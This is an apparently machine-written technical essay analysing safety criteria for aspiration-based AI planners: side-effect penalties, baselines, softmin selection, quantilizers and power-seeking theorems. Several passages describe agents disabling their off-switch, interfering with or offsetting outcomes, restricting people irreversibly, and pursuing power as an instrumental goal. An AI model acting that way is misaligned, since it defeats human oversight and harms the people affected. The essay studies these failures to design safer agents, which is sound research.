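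Soft selection doesn't protect the vase. With ten steps left, smashing it has a loss of zero and waiting has a loss of log 10, so a softmin rule with β = 1 makes smashing ten times as likely as waiting. If both actions always meet the aspiration, the vase has about a one in 40 million chance of surviving all ten steps. It would have a one in 1,024 chance if the robot chose between the two actions by tossing a coin at each step.

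Smashing the vase has a lower loss than waiting in every step but the last, even if we count the unpredictable pattern of shards as disorder. Suppose there are 100 equally likely patterns. Smashing the vase now has a loss of log 100, but waiting has a loss of log 901, because the robot could still produce any of these patterns in any of the nine remaining steps, or leave the vase intact.

The recursion gives a different result from the definition because it counts the agent's choices of action as well as the sequence of states, which is all the definition refers to. If the robot still has two actions after the vase breaks, neither of which has any effect, the recursion gives T · log 2 for both the intact and the broken vase, so the score favors neither. If the programmer adds a third action that becomes available only after the vase breaks, the broken vase scores T · log 3 and the score favors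 keeping the vase intact, even if the third action does nothing. The recursion and the definition agree only if the agent's latest action can be determined from each state.

The planner could follow the definition by maximizing the next state's entropy instead of the action's, but this has no equally simple formula and would bring back the preference for smashing.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) raises a similar objection to an earlier proposal for avoiding side effects by minimizing the agent's empowerment. It points out that empowerment, too, depends inappropriately on how the programmer encodes the actions.

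The vase example illustrates a more general problem. The disordering potential measures what the agent could still do, so the agent can lower it by permanently destroying its own options. This is useful if the agent gives up access that would let it blow up a power station, but harmful if removing an option also destroys something people value.

People also add entropy. Someone who moves unpredictably among four rooms every hour adds log 4 per hour, or about 11.1 over eight hours. Locking the person in one room hardly lowers the potential if the robot can unlock the door, because the robot could still restore the unpredictability. If the robot also throws away the key, the person no longer adds anything. Like low variance, this criterion can therefore give the agent a reason to restrict people, and this criterion's incentive is strongest for restrictions that no one can undo.

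### Doing what people usually do

The default-policy divergence compares the agent's policy π with a default policy π⁰, such as one learned from people. It is the expected sum, over all remaining steps, of

log( π(a | s) / π⁰(a | s) )

Suppose people knock the vase over in one step out of a thousand. An agent certain to smash it has a divergence of log 1000, about 6.9, in that step, whereas an agent certain to leave it alone has a divergence of only 0.001, so favoring low divergence protects the vase.

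However, it protects the vase only because people do. Suppose nine out of ten couriers leave the engine running while they deliver a parcel. Dima and colleagues use the same guess for the agent's own probability of every action, so the losses of two actions differ only by the logarithm of the ratio of their default probabilities. If the agent looks only at the current step, a softmin rule with β = 1 then reproduces people's habits, and the agent is nine times as likely to leave the engine running as to switch it off. Strengthening the safety criterion by raising β makes this common side effect even more common. With β = 2, the agent is 81 times as likely to leave the engine running as to switch it off.

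The score also treats harmless novelty like harmful novelty. A back street that one courier in a thousand uses gets the same loss as an equally rare shortcut through a flower bed. In states that people never reach, the default policy may be little more than a guess. Small departures from usual behaviour can also add up, as they did in Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulation.

### Leaving things as they were

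Heitzig's terminal-state distance looks at consequences instead. It is the expected distance d between the final state and the starting state s₀:

D(s, a, Eₐ) = Σₛ′ T(s, a)(s′) · [ d(s′, s₀) if the episode ends in s′, and otherwise the average of D(s′, a′, Eₐ′) over the agent's next choice ]

The designer has to choose d. If d is 0 for an intact vase and 1 for a broken one, the agent leaves the vase alone.

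*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure for planning problems that describe the world as a list of facts. It counts the facts that are true at the beginning or at the end, but not both. In one example, a truck starts at location C and has to take a green package from C to A and a blue one from B to C. It can deliver the blue package first and finish at A, or deliver the green package first and return to C with the blue one. Both plans have the same number of actions. The first changes six facts, because the truck and both packages each leave one place and arrive at another. The second changes only four, because the truck ends where it started. The measure therefore favours returning the truck to C, although this isn't one of the goals.

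Reducing disruption can raise a plan's cost. In a satellite task, the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 9 and changed eight facts, while the least disruptive plan changed only three but had a cost of 12. Most of the tasks that Pozanco and colleagues solved with an exact method showed no such conflict. The method solved 123 of 1,847 benchmark tasks when it put minimizing disruption ahead of minimizing cost. In 46 of these, it found a less disruptive plan than the ordinary planner did. In the other 77, the ordinary planner's lowest-cost plan was no more disruptive. The 123 solved tasks were the easier ones, so the proportions may differ in larger tasks.

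Counting changed facts gives a broken vase the same weight as a light left on, and Pozanco and colleagues want to let users assign weights in future. Comparing the initial and final states also misses temporary harm. A robot that blocks an emergency exit all afternoon and clears it before the episode ends has a distance of zero. Pozanco and colleagues also have a faster approximate method that counts changes as they happen, including those that the plan later reverses. They regard this as an inaccuracy, but it would be the better measure for someone who needs the exit in the meantime.

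### Counting the states the agent can no longer reach

A vase on the floor and a broken vase may be equally far from a vase on the table, depending on the choice of d, but only one of them can go back on the table. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore measure how much an agent reduces its ability to reach other states. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In the simplest version, this is the highest probability with which any policy gets from x to y. In the discounted version, states that take longer to reach count for less. The relative reachability penalty for being in state x instead of a baseline state b is

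(1/|S|) · Σₛ max( R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0 )

where |S| is the number of states. In the room with a single vase there are two states. If the robot smashes the vase, it can no longer reach the state with the intact vase, so the penalty is ½. The disordering potential falls for the same reason that this penalty rises, because the robot has lost an option.

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to distinguish small from large damage. A simpler penalty, which depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. The relative reachability penalty grows with each broken vase, but a short calculation suggests that it levels off quickly. A room with n vases has 2ⁿ combinations of broken and intact vases, and each breakage halves the number of combinations the agent can still reach. The penalty is therefore 0.5 for one broken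 vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, so an agent that has broken ten vases has almost no reason to spare the next ninety. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could reduce this problem but would make the criterion less generic.

The exact calculation is also feasible only in tiny environments, because it requires computing how reachable each state is from every other. Even a world described by twenty yes-or-no facts has about a million states and a trillion pairs of states.

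### Compared with what?

A measure of disruption compares the result of the agent's actions with a baseline state. The terminal-state distance uses the starting state as its baseline. This works if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise, the agent gets a bad score for changes it didn't cause, which gives it a reason to prevent them.

To demonstrate this, Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, and taking the sushi off the belt on the way adds no steps. An agent given a relative reachability penalty, with the starting state as the baseline, removed the sushi because the customer would otherwise have eaten it and made the starting state unreachable. They call this behaviour interference.

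The baseline can instead be the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The agent then has no reason to stop the customer from eating, but it may undo its own useful work. In another grid world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt. An intact vase is a difference from the baseline, where the vase is broken, so the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

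The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing in that step only. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The following results are for discounted relative reachability, with 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired one. In the third environment, the agent has to push a box out of its way without getting the box stuck in a corner.

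| Environment | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on the belt | 0.8 | 0 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| Vase on the belt | 0.98 | good | 0 | good |
| Box in the way | 0 | close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 |

In two of the three environments, the wrong baseline made the agent behave much worse than it would have without any penalty. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain this, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights in each case and kept the one that performed best. The results are averages over 20 training runs for each setting, but the environments are tiny and each was built to expose a particular fault.

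A planner with an aspiration set faces a situation much like the sushi example. Both routes reach the goal equally well, so both would meet any aspiration about reaching it. The disruption score alone would decide between them, and under hard selection even a very small preference for removing the sushi would make the planner remove it.

Offsetting is sometimes desirable. A robot that takes milk from the fridge should close the door afterwards, and the truck should perhaps return to its depot. With a stepwise baseline, the open door becomes the new normal state once the robot has opened it, so closing it doesn't improve the score and may even worsen it. Comparing the final state with the starting state handles the door correctly but mishandles the sushi, which the stepwise baseline handles correctly.

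Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that drives a car along a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any point, the car would crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no damage compared with doing nothing. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a designer would have to define such a baseline for every task.

Some effects are delayed. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact in the next step, and by the time it breaks, the stepwise baseline includes the broken vase. To account for this, the planner can simulate the agent taking the action and then doing nothing for many steps, and compare the result with the agent doing nothing from the start of that step. This requires a good model of the world, which SatisfIA's designs already assume.

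### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies several auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N that need not have anything to do with the task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest expected reward of the i-th kind that the agent could still collect after taking action a, with later rewards counting slightly less. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

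P(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

The agent then maximizes its task reward minus λ · P(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅). The division makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant.

The idea is that a large disruption usually affects many goals at once. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, probably including the one the designer should have specified. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly drawn auxiliary reward functions were enough to produce conservative behaviour, so their agents needed no information about which side effects mattered.

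Random functions may be less useful in larger worlds. Suppose again that a room contains ten vases, and an auxiliary function gives each of the 1,024 combinations of broken and intact vases a random reward between 0 and 1. If we ignore the time it takes to reach each state, the best reward the robot can still reach averages 1024/1025 while all the vases are intact and 512/513 after it breaks one. Breaking the first vase therefore lowers the average by only about 0.001. Breaking the last one lowers it by about 0.17, because the robot can then reach only one state instead of two. The penalty for breaking a vase is therefore smallest when all ten are intact. A designer could avoid this by using one reward function for each vase, but would then have to list the vases.

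Unlike the standard form of relative reachability, this penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains mainly because of shutdown. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing would end its ability to pursue any goal, and disabling the off-switch would preserve that ability. Counting gains discourages the agent from disabling the switch, which a penalty on losses alone would allow. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments with inaction since the start as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, and left it alone when they counted all changes. However, counting gains also discourages useful improvements.

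If shutdown is delayed, the penalty can still be too small to stop the agent from disabling its off-switch. Suppose an auxiliary function gives the agent a reward of 1 for every step in which it is on, with each step counting 0.4 per cent less than the one before. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does so immediately, its attainable reward is 250. If it does nothing in the first step, it can still disable the switch in the second, so its attainable reward is 249. The penalty is only 1, although the difference between staying on and being off is far greater. A version of the agent that learned without a model failed the off-switch test for this reason. Simulating several steps of inaction, as with the vase on the belt, makes the penalty reflect the full difference.

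Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the attainable rewards with scores from several overseers to restrain AI agents that edit code or play text games. They report substantially fewer ethical violations in the games, with little loss of reward.

Agents in these experiments weigh a penalty against a reward, so the designer has to find the right balance. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer collect any auxiliary reward. The penalty then equals λ, so if the task reward is 1 and λ is greater than 1, the agent never goes to the goal. A planner with an aspiration set doesn't have this problem, because its target requires it to do the task and the disruption score only ranks the ways of doing it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an omelette. If the user wants one, every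 acceptable plan breaks some eggs, so the broken eggs don't affect the ranking, but a plan that also breaks a vase still scores worse than one that doesn't.

The same feature means that the planner never rejects a task for being too disruptive. To change this, the user could add the terminal-state distance as an evaluation metric with an upper limit. The planner would then report that the request is infeasible if no plan stays below the limit.

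### Are short plans safer?

A user could also try to limit side effects by limiting how long the agent works. An agent that finishes in ten minutes has little time to gather resources or gain influence over the people around it. Short plans also depend on fewer predictions. If each step goes as the model predicts with probability 0.98, independently of the others, a ten-step plan goes entirely as predicted 82 per cent of the time, and a fifty-step plan only 36 per cent.

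Dima and colleagues don't include plan length among their safety criteria, but the project proposal *SatisfIA* puts a time limit in the aspiration itself. In its example, a robot butler should make 100 to 150 millilitres of tea at 70 to 80 degrees, take at most ten minutes, use at most one dollar's worth of resources, and succeed with at least 95 per cent probability.

The user can express the time limit by adding a metric that rises by 1 for every minute until the task is complete. An upper limit on the metric's expected Total restricts only the average duration. If the user wants every cup within ten minutes, the designer can end the episode after that time.

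Unlike a time limit, a score that ranks shorter plans as better gives the butler a reason to finish in four minutes instead of eight, so it can reward force and haste.

In the courier example, suppose the user wants exactly four deliveries and accepts a disturbance of up to 4. The courier can work carefully on both days, which causes a disturbance of 2, or rush on the first day and rest on the second, which causes a disturbance of 4. If it minimizes the number of working days, it rushes and doubles the disturbance. If the designer adds the disturbance to the score and counts each unit as w days, the careful plan scores 2 + 2w and the rushed plan 1 + 4w. The careful plan has the lower score only if w is greater than ½, so the designer has to decide how much extra disturbance to accept for each day saved.

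The grid world with the box provides some experimental evidence. Krakovna and colleagues' agent lost one point for every move and gained 50 for reaching the goal. Without a side-effects penalty, it took the shortest path and pushed the box into a corner where no one could recover it. The safe path was only slightly longer. In Pozanco and colleagues' satellite task, the less disruptive plan also had the higher plan cost.

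Checking a map, waiting for someone to unlock a gate and asking for permission all lengthen a plan, so a preference for short plans discourages them. If one plan is a third as long as another, it is safer only if its risk per step is less than about three times as high. Steps that replace caution with force may well exceed that limit. Plan length also depends on what counts as a step, so an agent can shorten its plan to a single action by getting another system to do the work.

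Disruption scores can also fail to reflect side effects when episodes are short. If a robot leaves a tap running and the episode ends a minute later, the floor is only slightly wet in the final state, even though the flat will be flooded by evening. To detect this, the planner has to continue the simulation after the agent has finished. A limit on the agent's working time should therefore not limit how far ahead the planner checks for damage.

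MONA, a training method that a team at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, limits the agent's horizon by rewarding each action for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer considers it, but not for what it leads to later. The agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a trick that works only several steps later, unless the overseer approves of the preparation. In tests with language models and in a grid world, the method prevented multi-step tricks that ordinary reinforcement learning produced. These results support the concern about agents that pursue long plans of their own, but they don't show that short plans are safer, because an agent trained with MONA can carry out a long task one approved step at a time. An agent that minimizes plan length, by contrast, has to look ahead to the end of the task to find the quickest way to finish it.

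A generous time limit keeps most of the benefit of short plans without rewarding haste. If the courier has up to two days to make four deliveries, it can work carefully on both days, and the planner can use a disruption score to choose that plan over a rushed one. With a one-day limit, the courier can make all four deliveries only by rushing.

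## When does picking the safest acceptable plan become optimization again?

A planner that always picks the acceptable plan with the lowest disruption score is solving an optimization problem. The aspiration set limits which plans it considers, but it searches those plans for a minimum as thoroughly as a maximizer searches for a maximum.

### Linear scores make a constrained maximizer

Many scores add up over an episode. Each action a in each state s contributes a fixed loss ℓ(s, a), such as the disturbance it causes, so the expected score is the sum of x(s, a) · ℓ(s, a), where x is the occupancy measure. Such a score is linear in x. The number of working days fits this form, and so does terminal-state distance, because the step that ends the episode can carry the whole distance as its loss. The aspiration set also consists of linear conditions on x, so the planner solves a linear program:

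minimize Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) · ℓ(s, a), subject to Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) · f(s, a) ∈ E

The program also includes the usual conditions that make x an occupancy measure. The resulting problem is a constrained Markov decision process. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the same program in its standard form, with a reward to maximize and lower limits on other quantities. Here the reward is −ℓ, and the limits come from the aspiration set.

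Suppose the courier has to make exactly five expected deliveries in its two days and minimizes the expected disturbance. It never rests. If it rushes on a fraction r of its days and works carefully on the others, it makes 2 · (2 + 2r) expected deliveries, which equals five when r = ¼. The courier therefore works carefully three times as often as it rushes, and the expected disturbance is 2 · (¾ · 1 + ¼ · 4) = 3.5.

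Without the condition on deliveries, some optimal policy would never randomize. Each condition adds at most one state in which the agent has to randomize. To see why, take an optimal solution x at a corner of the linear program's feasible region. It has at most as many nonzero entries as there are independent equations that hold there. There is one equation for each state the agent reaches and at most one more for each side of the aspiration set that the solution touches. Each reached state needs at least one nonzero entry, for the action the agent takes there. If the solution touches K sides, at most K nonzero entries are left over, so the agent randomizes in at most K states.

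The courier reaches two states and has one condition, so three nonzero entries are enough. It can work carefully on the first day and rush with probability ½ on the second. Rushing with probability ¼ on each day is equally good.

*Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) proved the bound of K states for agents judged by long-run averages. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extended it to models with infinitely many states in which later rewards count less. An agent in such a model may return to the same state and randomize again on each visit, but the paper also constructs an optimal policy that stops randomizing after some step.

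In Heitzig's apple task, an exact target for the expected Total leaves 3,107 dimensions of freedom across 259 states. An agent that strictly minimizes a linear score needs to randomize in at most one of those states. If the score is the sum of the squared daily changes, the agent has no freedom left in the states it reaches, because it has to harvest two apples every day. Strict optimization does no harm here, since the score measures the right thing.

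The linear program also yields a price for each condition. For the courier, one more expected delivery costs 1.5 units of disturbance, and an optimal policy takes only actions that maximize

1.5 × deliveries − disturbance

Careful work and rushing both score 2 per day, while resting scores 0. The courier behaves like a maximizer of a reward that nobody specified, as it would with a target on the boundary of the feasibility set. Moving the target into the interior doesn't prevent this, because the score acts as an additional dimension and minimizing it pushes the plan to the boundary of the larger space.

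The policy can also be arbitrary in states that the optimal solution never reaches, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* points out. If the world model is wrong and the agent ends up in such a state, the safety score has not influenced what the agent does next, unless the planner computes a new plan.

### Variance pushes to a corner, entropy to the interior

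Variance isn't linear in the occupancy measure, but minimizing it also favours extreme policies. Suppose the agent draws one of two policies before the episode, the first with probability p. If their expected Totals are m₁ and m₂, the variance of the mixture is

p · Var₁ + (1 − p) · Var₂ + p(1 − p) · ‖m₁ − m₂‖²

The last term is never negative, so the mixture has at least the average variance of its two parts (variance is concave under mixing). At least one part therefore has no more variance than the mixture, so an agent with no other constraints can reach the lowest variance without randomizing.

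Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this for policies that can depend on the past. Once we fix all the agent's random draws, its policy is deterministic, and the average variance of these deterministic policies can't exceed the variance of the original policy. But the highest variance usually requires randomization. For example, an agent that can receive either 0 or 1 gets the most variance from a fair coin toss.

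An aspiration set complicates this because the plans in an acceptable mixture may be unacceptable on their own. No deterministic plan gives the courier an expected Total of (4, 3), so even the lowest-variance plan that achieves it has to randomize. With the expected Total fixed, minimizing the variance is the same as minimizing the expected squared length of the Total. That quantity is linear in the occupancy measure once the state includes the running Total, so the problem is again a constrained Markov decision process.

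Related results hold for other measures of risk. In *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Xia (2017) fixed the mean at an arbitrary value and proved that a deterministic policy does at least as well as any randomized policy generated from deterministic policies with that mean. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance* (2020) shows that a deterministic policy can also be optimal for a weighted combination of mean and variance. According to *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022), these results hold because the measures penalize the uncertainty that comes from mixing. A risk-seeking agent may need to randomize, but only in one state, as *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows for a measure that averages over one tail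 of the reward distribution.

Entropy is also concave, but an agent that values randomness maximizes it, so the solution lies in the interior. The formula that Dima and colleagues derive for the most disordering policy gives every action a positive probability. If the courier maximizes the entropy of its actions while making five deliveries in expectation, then each day it rests with probability 21.6 per cent, works carefully with 31.8 per cent and rushes with 46.6 per cent.

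| How the courier makes five expected deliveries | Expected disturbance | Chance of two rushed days |
|---|---|---|
| Careful first day, then a coin toss between careful work and rushing | 3.5 | 0% |
| Careful with probability ¾ and rushed with probability ¼ each day | 3.5 | 6% |
| Maximum entropy | 4.4 | 22% |
| Rushed with probability ⅝ and resting with probability ⅜ each day | 5 | 39% |

The plan with maximum entropy is in the interior, but it causes a quarter more disturbance than the first plan and rushes on both days in more than a fifth of episodes. Avoiding corners hedges against a wrong score, but it gives the agent a worse plan when the score is right.

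A small change in a formula can change which behavior a criterion favors. The exact divergence from a default policy includes the agent's own entropy, so an agent that minimizes it copies the default policy as closely as the task allows. If nine out of ten couriers leave the engine running, this agent does so 90 per cent of the time. However, Dima and colleagues replace the agent's own probability at the current step with a constant guess, which removes the entropy term for that step. An agent that minimizes the resulting score always leaves the engine running.

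### The softmin rule is an optimum too

The softmin rule is a compromise between a low loss and high entropy. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat it as the exact solution to an optimization problem. The agent chooses the probabilities that minimize

E[L] − H/β

where E[L] is the expected loss and H is the entropy of its choice. Physicists call this kind of quantity a free energy. The proof takes one line. Let p be the softmin distribution and Z the sum of exp(−β · L(a)) over all actions. For any other distribution q,

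E_q[L] − H(q)/β = −(log Z)/β + KL(q‖p)/β

The first term on the right is the same for every q, and the second is positive unless q equals p.

As Ortega and Braun explain, we can also read the rule as minimizing the expected loss with a lower limit on entropy, or as maximizing entropy with an upper limit on the expected loss. In their theory, entropy accounts for the resources needed to work out a decision, and an agent with unlimited resources has an infinite β. SatisfIA's designs use the same mathematics, but the planner has already computed all the losses and randomizes only for safety.

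The SatisfIA team's ban on maximizing functions of the world may still allow an agent to maximize entropy or minimize free energy, because these depend on the agent's own policy. But free energy includes the expected loss, and a loss such as disturbance is a function of the world, so the distinction blurs. When β is small, the entropy term dominates and the exemption seems reasonable. As β grows, the agent becomes the kind of optimizer the team wants to rule out, and no particular value of β marks the change.

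### How many bits of selection?

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform draw measures how much the agent selects. Using logarithms to base 2 gives the result in bits. Suppose 100 actions are acceptable, one has a loss of 0 and the others have a loss of 1. Always taking the best action amounts to log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The softmin rule gives the following results:

| β | Probability of the best action | Expected loss | Divergence from uniform |
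|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.99 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 7% | 0.93 | 0.11 bits |
| 5 | 60% | 0.40 | 3.0 bits |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.004 | 6.6 bits |

Most of the change happens between β = 2 and β = 10, because the best action becomes more likely than all the others together once β exceeds ln 99, or about 4.6. With a million acceptable actions, the threshold would be 13.8, and the best action would have only a 2 per cent probability at β = 10. So even with losses on a fixed scale, a designer can't tell from β alone whether selection is soft.

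The divergence limits how much selection can change the agent's behaviour. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of D bits can raise the probability of any event by at most √(D · ln 2 / 2). At β = 2 the limit is 20 percentage points, regardless of what the score omits. At β = 5 the limit is above 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

Two rules that select with the same number of bits can differ in how well they protect against mistakes in the score. A quantilizer that draws uniformly from the top ten of the 100 actions selects with 3.3 bits, slightly more than the softmin rule with β = 5. But it makes no action more than ten times as likely as a uniform draw would, while the softmin rule makes the best-scoring action sixty times as likely. If a mistake in the score makes that action look best, the quantilizer is much safer.

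Selection can also be measured in bits from the outcome instead of the policy. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed counting how many possible outcomes rank at least as high as the one an agent achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* converts that count, as a fraction of all possible outcomes, into bits, so the second-best of eight outcomes counts as log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. On this measure, an agent that draws the best of 100 actions by luck scores 6.64 bits, the same as one that searched for it.

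A commenter in the discussion *measuring optimization power* compared this with a fallacy about p-values, which statisticians use to judge how surprising a result is. A result that would be unlikely without an optimizer may be even less likely with one. If we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that no optimizer was involved. The divergence is the better measure for judging the design of a planner whose probabilities we can calculate.

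### More steps and more criteria

Selection adds up over time. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) points out that when an agent splits a decision into several steps, the information required for each step adds up to the information required for the whole decision. If the agent faces 100 actions like those in the table at every step and uses β = 2, each step adds 0.11 bits. After 26 steps, Pinsker's inequality no longer gives any guarantee for the whole episode. After 60 steps, the agent has selected about as much as if it had taken the best of 100 actions with certainty once.

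Over 1,000 steps, the planner takes the best action about 70 times. A uniform draw would take it about 10 times, and its chance of reaching 70 is less than one in 10³³. Selection that looks mild at each step can produce an episode that would practically never happen under uniform draws. Whether this matters depends on how the harm occurs. If the supposedly best action does a little damage each time, the total damage is about seven times that of a uniform draw, however long the episode lasts. If the damage requires a particular combination of steps, its probability can increase much more than sevenfold.

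Heitzig's automatic choice of β doesn't stop this growth, because it only limits how much more likely the best action is than the worst at each step. If the best action is ten times as likely as the worst each day, then over seven days a plan that always takes the best action is ten million times as likely as one that always takes the worst.

Adding criteria can also make selection stronger. Suppose a designer uses ten criteria, each with losses from 0 to 1, and sets β to a small value, 1. If the rule adds the losses, an action that is perfect on all ten is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one that is as bad as possible on all ten. For these two actions, the rule works like β = 10 on a single criterion.

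If the rule averages the losses instead, each criterion loses influence. With β = 5, an action that is as bad as possible on one criterion and perfect on the other nine has an average loss of 0.1, so it is only 39 per cent less likely to be chosen than a perfect action. Turning criteria into upper limits avoids both problems, but it leaves fewer acceptable plans.

Heitzig himself has explored soft maximization of a function of the world. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, he and Ram Potham make the probability of an action proportional to the absolute value of its long-term metric value, which is always negative, raised to the power −β. They keep β finite partly in case their metric misses an important aspect of power. With β = 5, an action whose value is half as far below zero as another's is 32 times as likely, whatever the units.

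They tested this rule in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go. They had hoped for this behaviour, but it also suggests that an agent with a finite β can still carry out a coordinated plan, so softness alone would not stop an agent that follows a wrong metric.

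### What counts as a maximizer?

Some critics doubt that non-maximizing agents can exist. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) summarizes the view in classical decision theory that an agent is rational if it acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose the action with the highest expected utility. The critics argue that if an agent never makes a circle of trades that leaves it poorer, some utility function describes its preferences. They would therefore assume that the agent maximizes some function and ask which one.

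Heitzig replies that such a function is too easy to find, so his definition of a maximizer includes the search. For any deterministic program P with input x and output y, the output maximizes the function f(x, y) that is 1 if y = P(x) and 0 otherwise, but we have to know P before we can write f down.

Aspirations also cause a technical problem for the critics' argument. A robot that has to bring home ten apples on average may accept a coin toss between 0 and 20 apples but reject a guaranteed 0 and a guaranteed 20. No utility function of the number of apples explains these choices, since the expected utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of 0 and 20, so it can't exceed both. A function that describes this robot must also depend on probabilities or on the robot's instructions.

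This doesn't necessarily make the robot exploitable. It would be exploitable if it paid for another toss whenever the coin landed on 0, but SatisfIA's planner has no reason to do so, because it updates its aspiration to 0 or 20 apples once it has drawn its action.

We can make the dispute more concrete by asking whether a simple function of the world predicts what the agent will do when its options change. Suppose the courier can now also work at night, which brings 3 deliveries and a recorded disturbance of 2.2. The function 1.5 × deliveries − disturbance gives night work a score of 2.3, compared with 2 for careful work or rushing, so it predicts that the courier will start working at night. A courier that strictly minimizes disturbance does so, because one careful day and one night shift still bring five deliveries and lower the recorded disturbance from 3.5 to 3.2. The disturbance score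 of night work makes no difference to a courier that draws its plan uniformly from the acceptable ones.

The strict minimizer is therefore a maximizer by either definition. It searches for the best value of a function of the world, and we can predict its behaviour well from that function. Calling its score a safety criterion doesn't change this. Both sides can accept the guarantee for the expected Total, because its proof doesn't depend on what we call the agent.

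They can still disagree about the softmin rule. It evaluates every action and doesn't simply take the best one, but its probabilities exactly optimize a function that includes the expected loss. In the table, its behaviour differs clearly from always taking the best action at β = 2, but hardly differs at β = 10. The planner's reference policies raise a similar question, because the planner finds them by maximizing but doesn't have to follow them.

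### When a wrong safety score does less damage than a wrong goal

Suppose the designer accidentally reverses the sign of the disturbance score, so that the courier looks for the plan with the most disturbance. Without night work, the worst way to make exactly five expected deliveries is to rush on five-eighths of days and rest on the others, which raises the expected disturbance from 3.5 to 5. Even with its safety score reversed, this courier causes less disturbance than one that maximizes deliveries, which rushes every day and causes a disturbance of 8.

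In general, a wrong safety score can't cause more harm than the most harmful acceptable policy, whereas a wrong task objective can lead a maximizer to the most harmful of all feasible policies. The protection is the difference between these two harms, and it shrinks as the aspiration set grows. If the user accepts anything from three to eight deliveries, the courier with the reversed score also rushes every day and causes a disturbance of 8.

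An exact target for deliveries offers little protection if the harm doesn't depend much on the number of deliveries. Suppose the recorded disturbance counts complaints, and residents who wake up at night rarely complain. If the true disturbance of a night shift is 6 instead of 2.2, the plan that looked best has a true disturbance of 1 + 6 = 7, twice that of the plan it replaced and almost as much as rushing on both days. The courier chose it because it met the target exactly and had the lowest recorded disturbance. The user could prevent this by adding night work as a metric with a low upper limit, but only after recognizing the problem.

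Errors in a generic score also spread further than errors in a single task's objective. If a thousand robots with different tasks use the same disruption score, they all share its omissions, even if their users specify every task well. But the variety of tasks gives people more chances to notice what the score leaves out, and the designer can correct it for all the robots at once.

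## Do these agents still have reasons to seek power or build maximizers?

Power is useful for almost any target, so philosophers and AI researchers call it an instrumentally convergent goal. An agent is more likely to succeed if nobody can switch it off, whether it should bring home ten apples or ten thousand. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the tendency to seek power doesn't depend on maximization.

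### Counting the reasons to stay alive

Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man, a video game in which a character roams a maze and avoids ghosts. Suppose the character can only die immediately, survive and end up with a cherry, or survive and end up with an apple. The agent assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in one of six possible orders.

| Value of death | Number of orders | Maximizer | Satisficer that accepts 3 or more | Softmin rule with β = 1 |
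|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | dies | dies half the time | dies 99.3% of the time |
| 5 | 2 | survives | dies half the time | dies 0.7% of the time |
| 0 | 2 | survives | survives | almost always survives |

The maximizer survives in four of the six orders. The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die in two orders, and equally likely to do either in the other four. Even an agent that minimizes value survives in four orders, because it dies only if death has the value 0.

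The general theorem concerns a set of outcomes A, such as death, and another set B, such as the two fruits. A decision rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if every assignment of values that makes A more likely than B has n different rearrangements that make B more likely than A, and no two of these assignments share any of these n rearrangements. The rearrangements that favour B then outnumber those that favour A by at least n to one, because each one that favours A is matched with n others that favour B. In the example, n is 2 because the agent can swap the value of death with that of either fruit.

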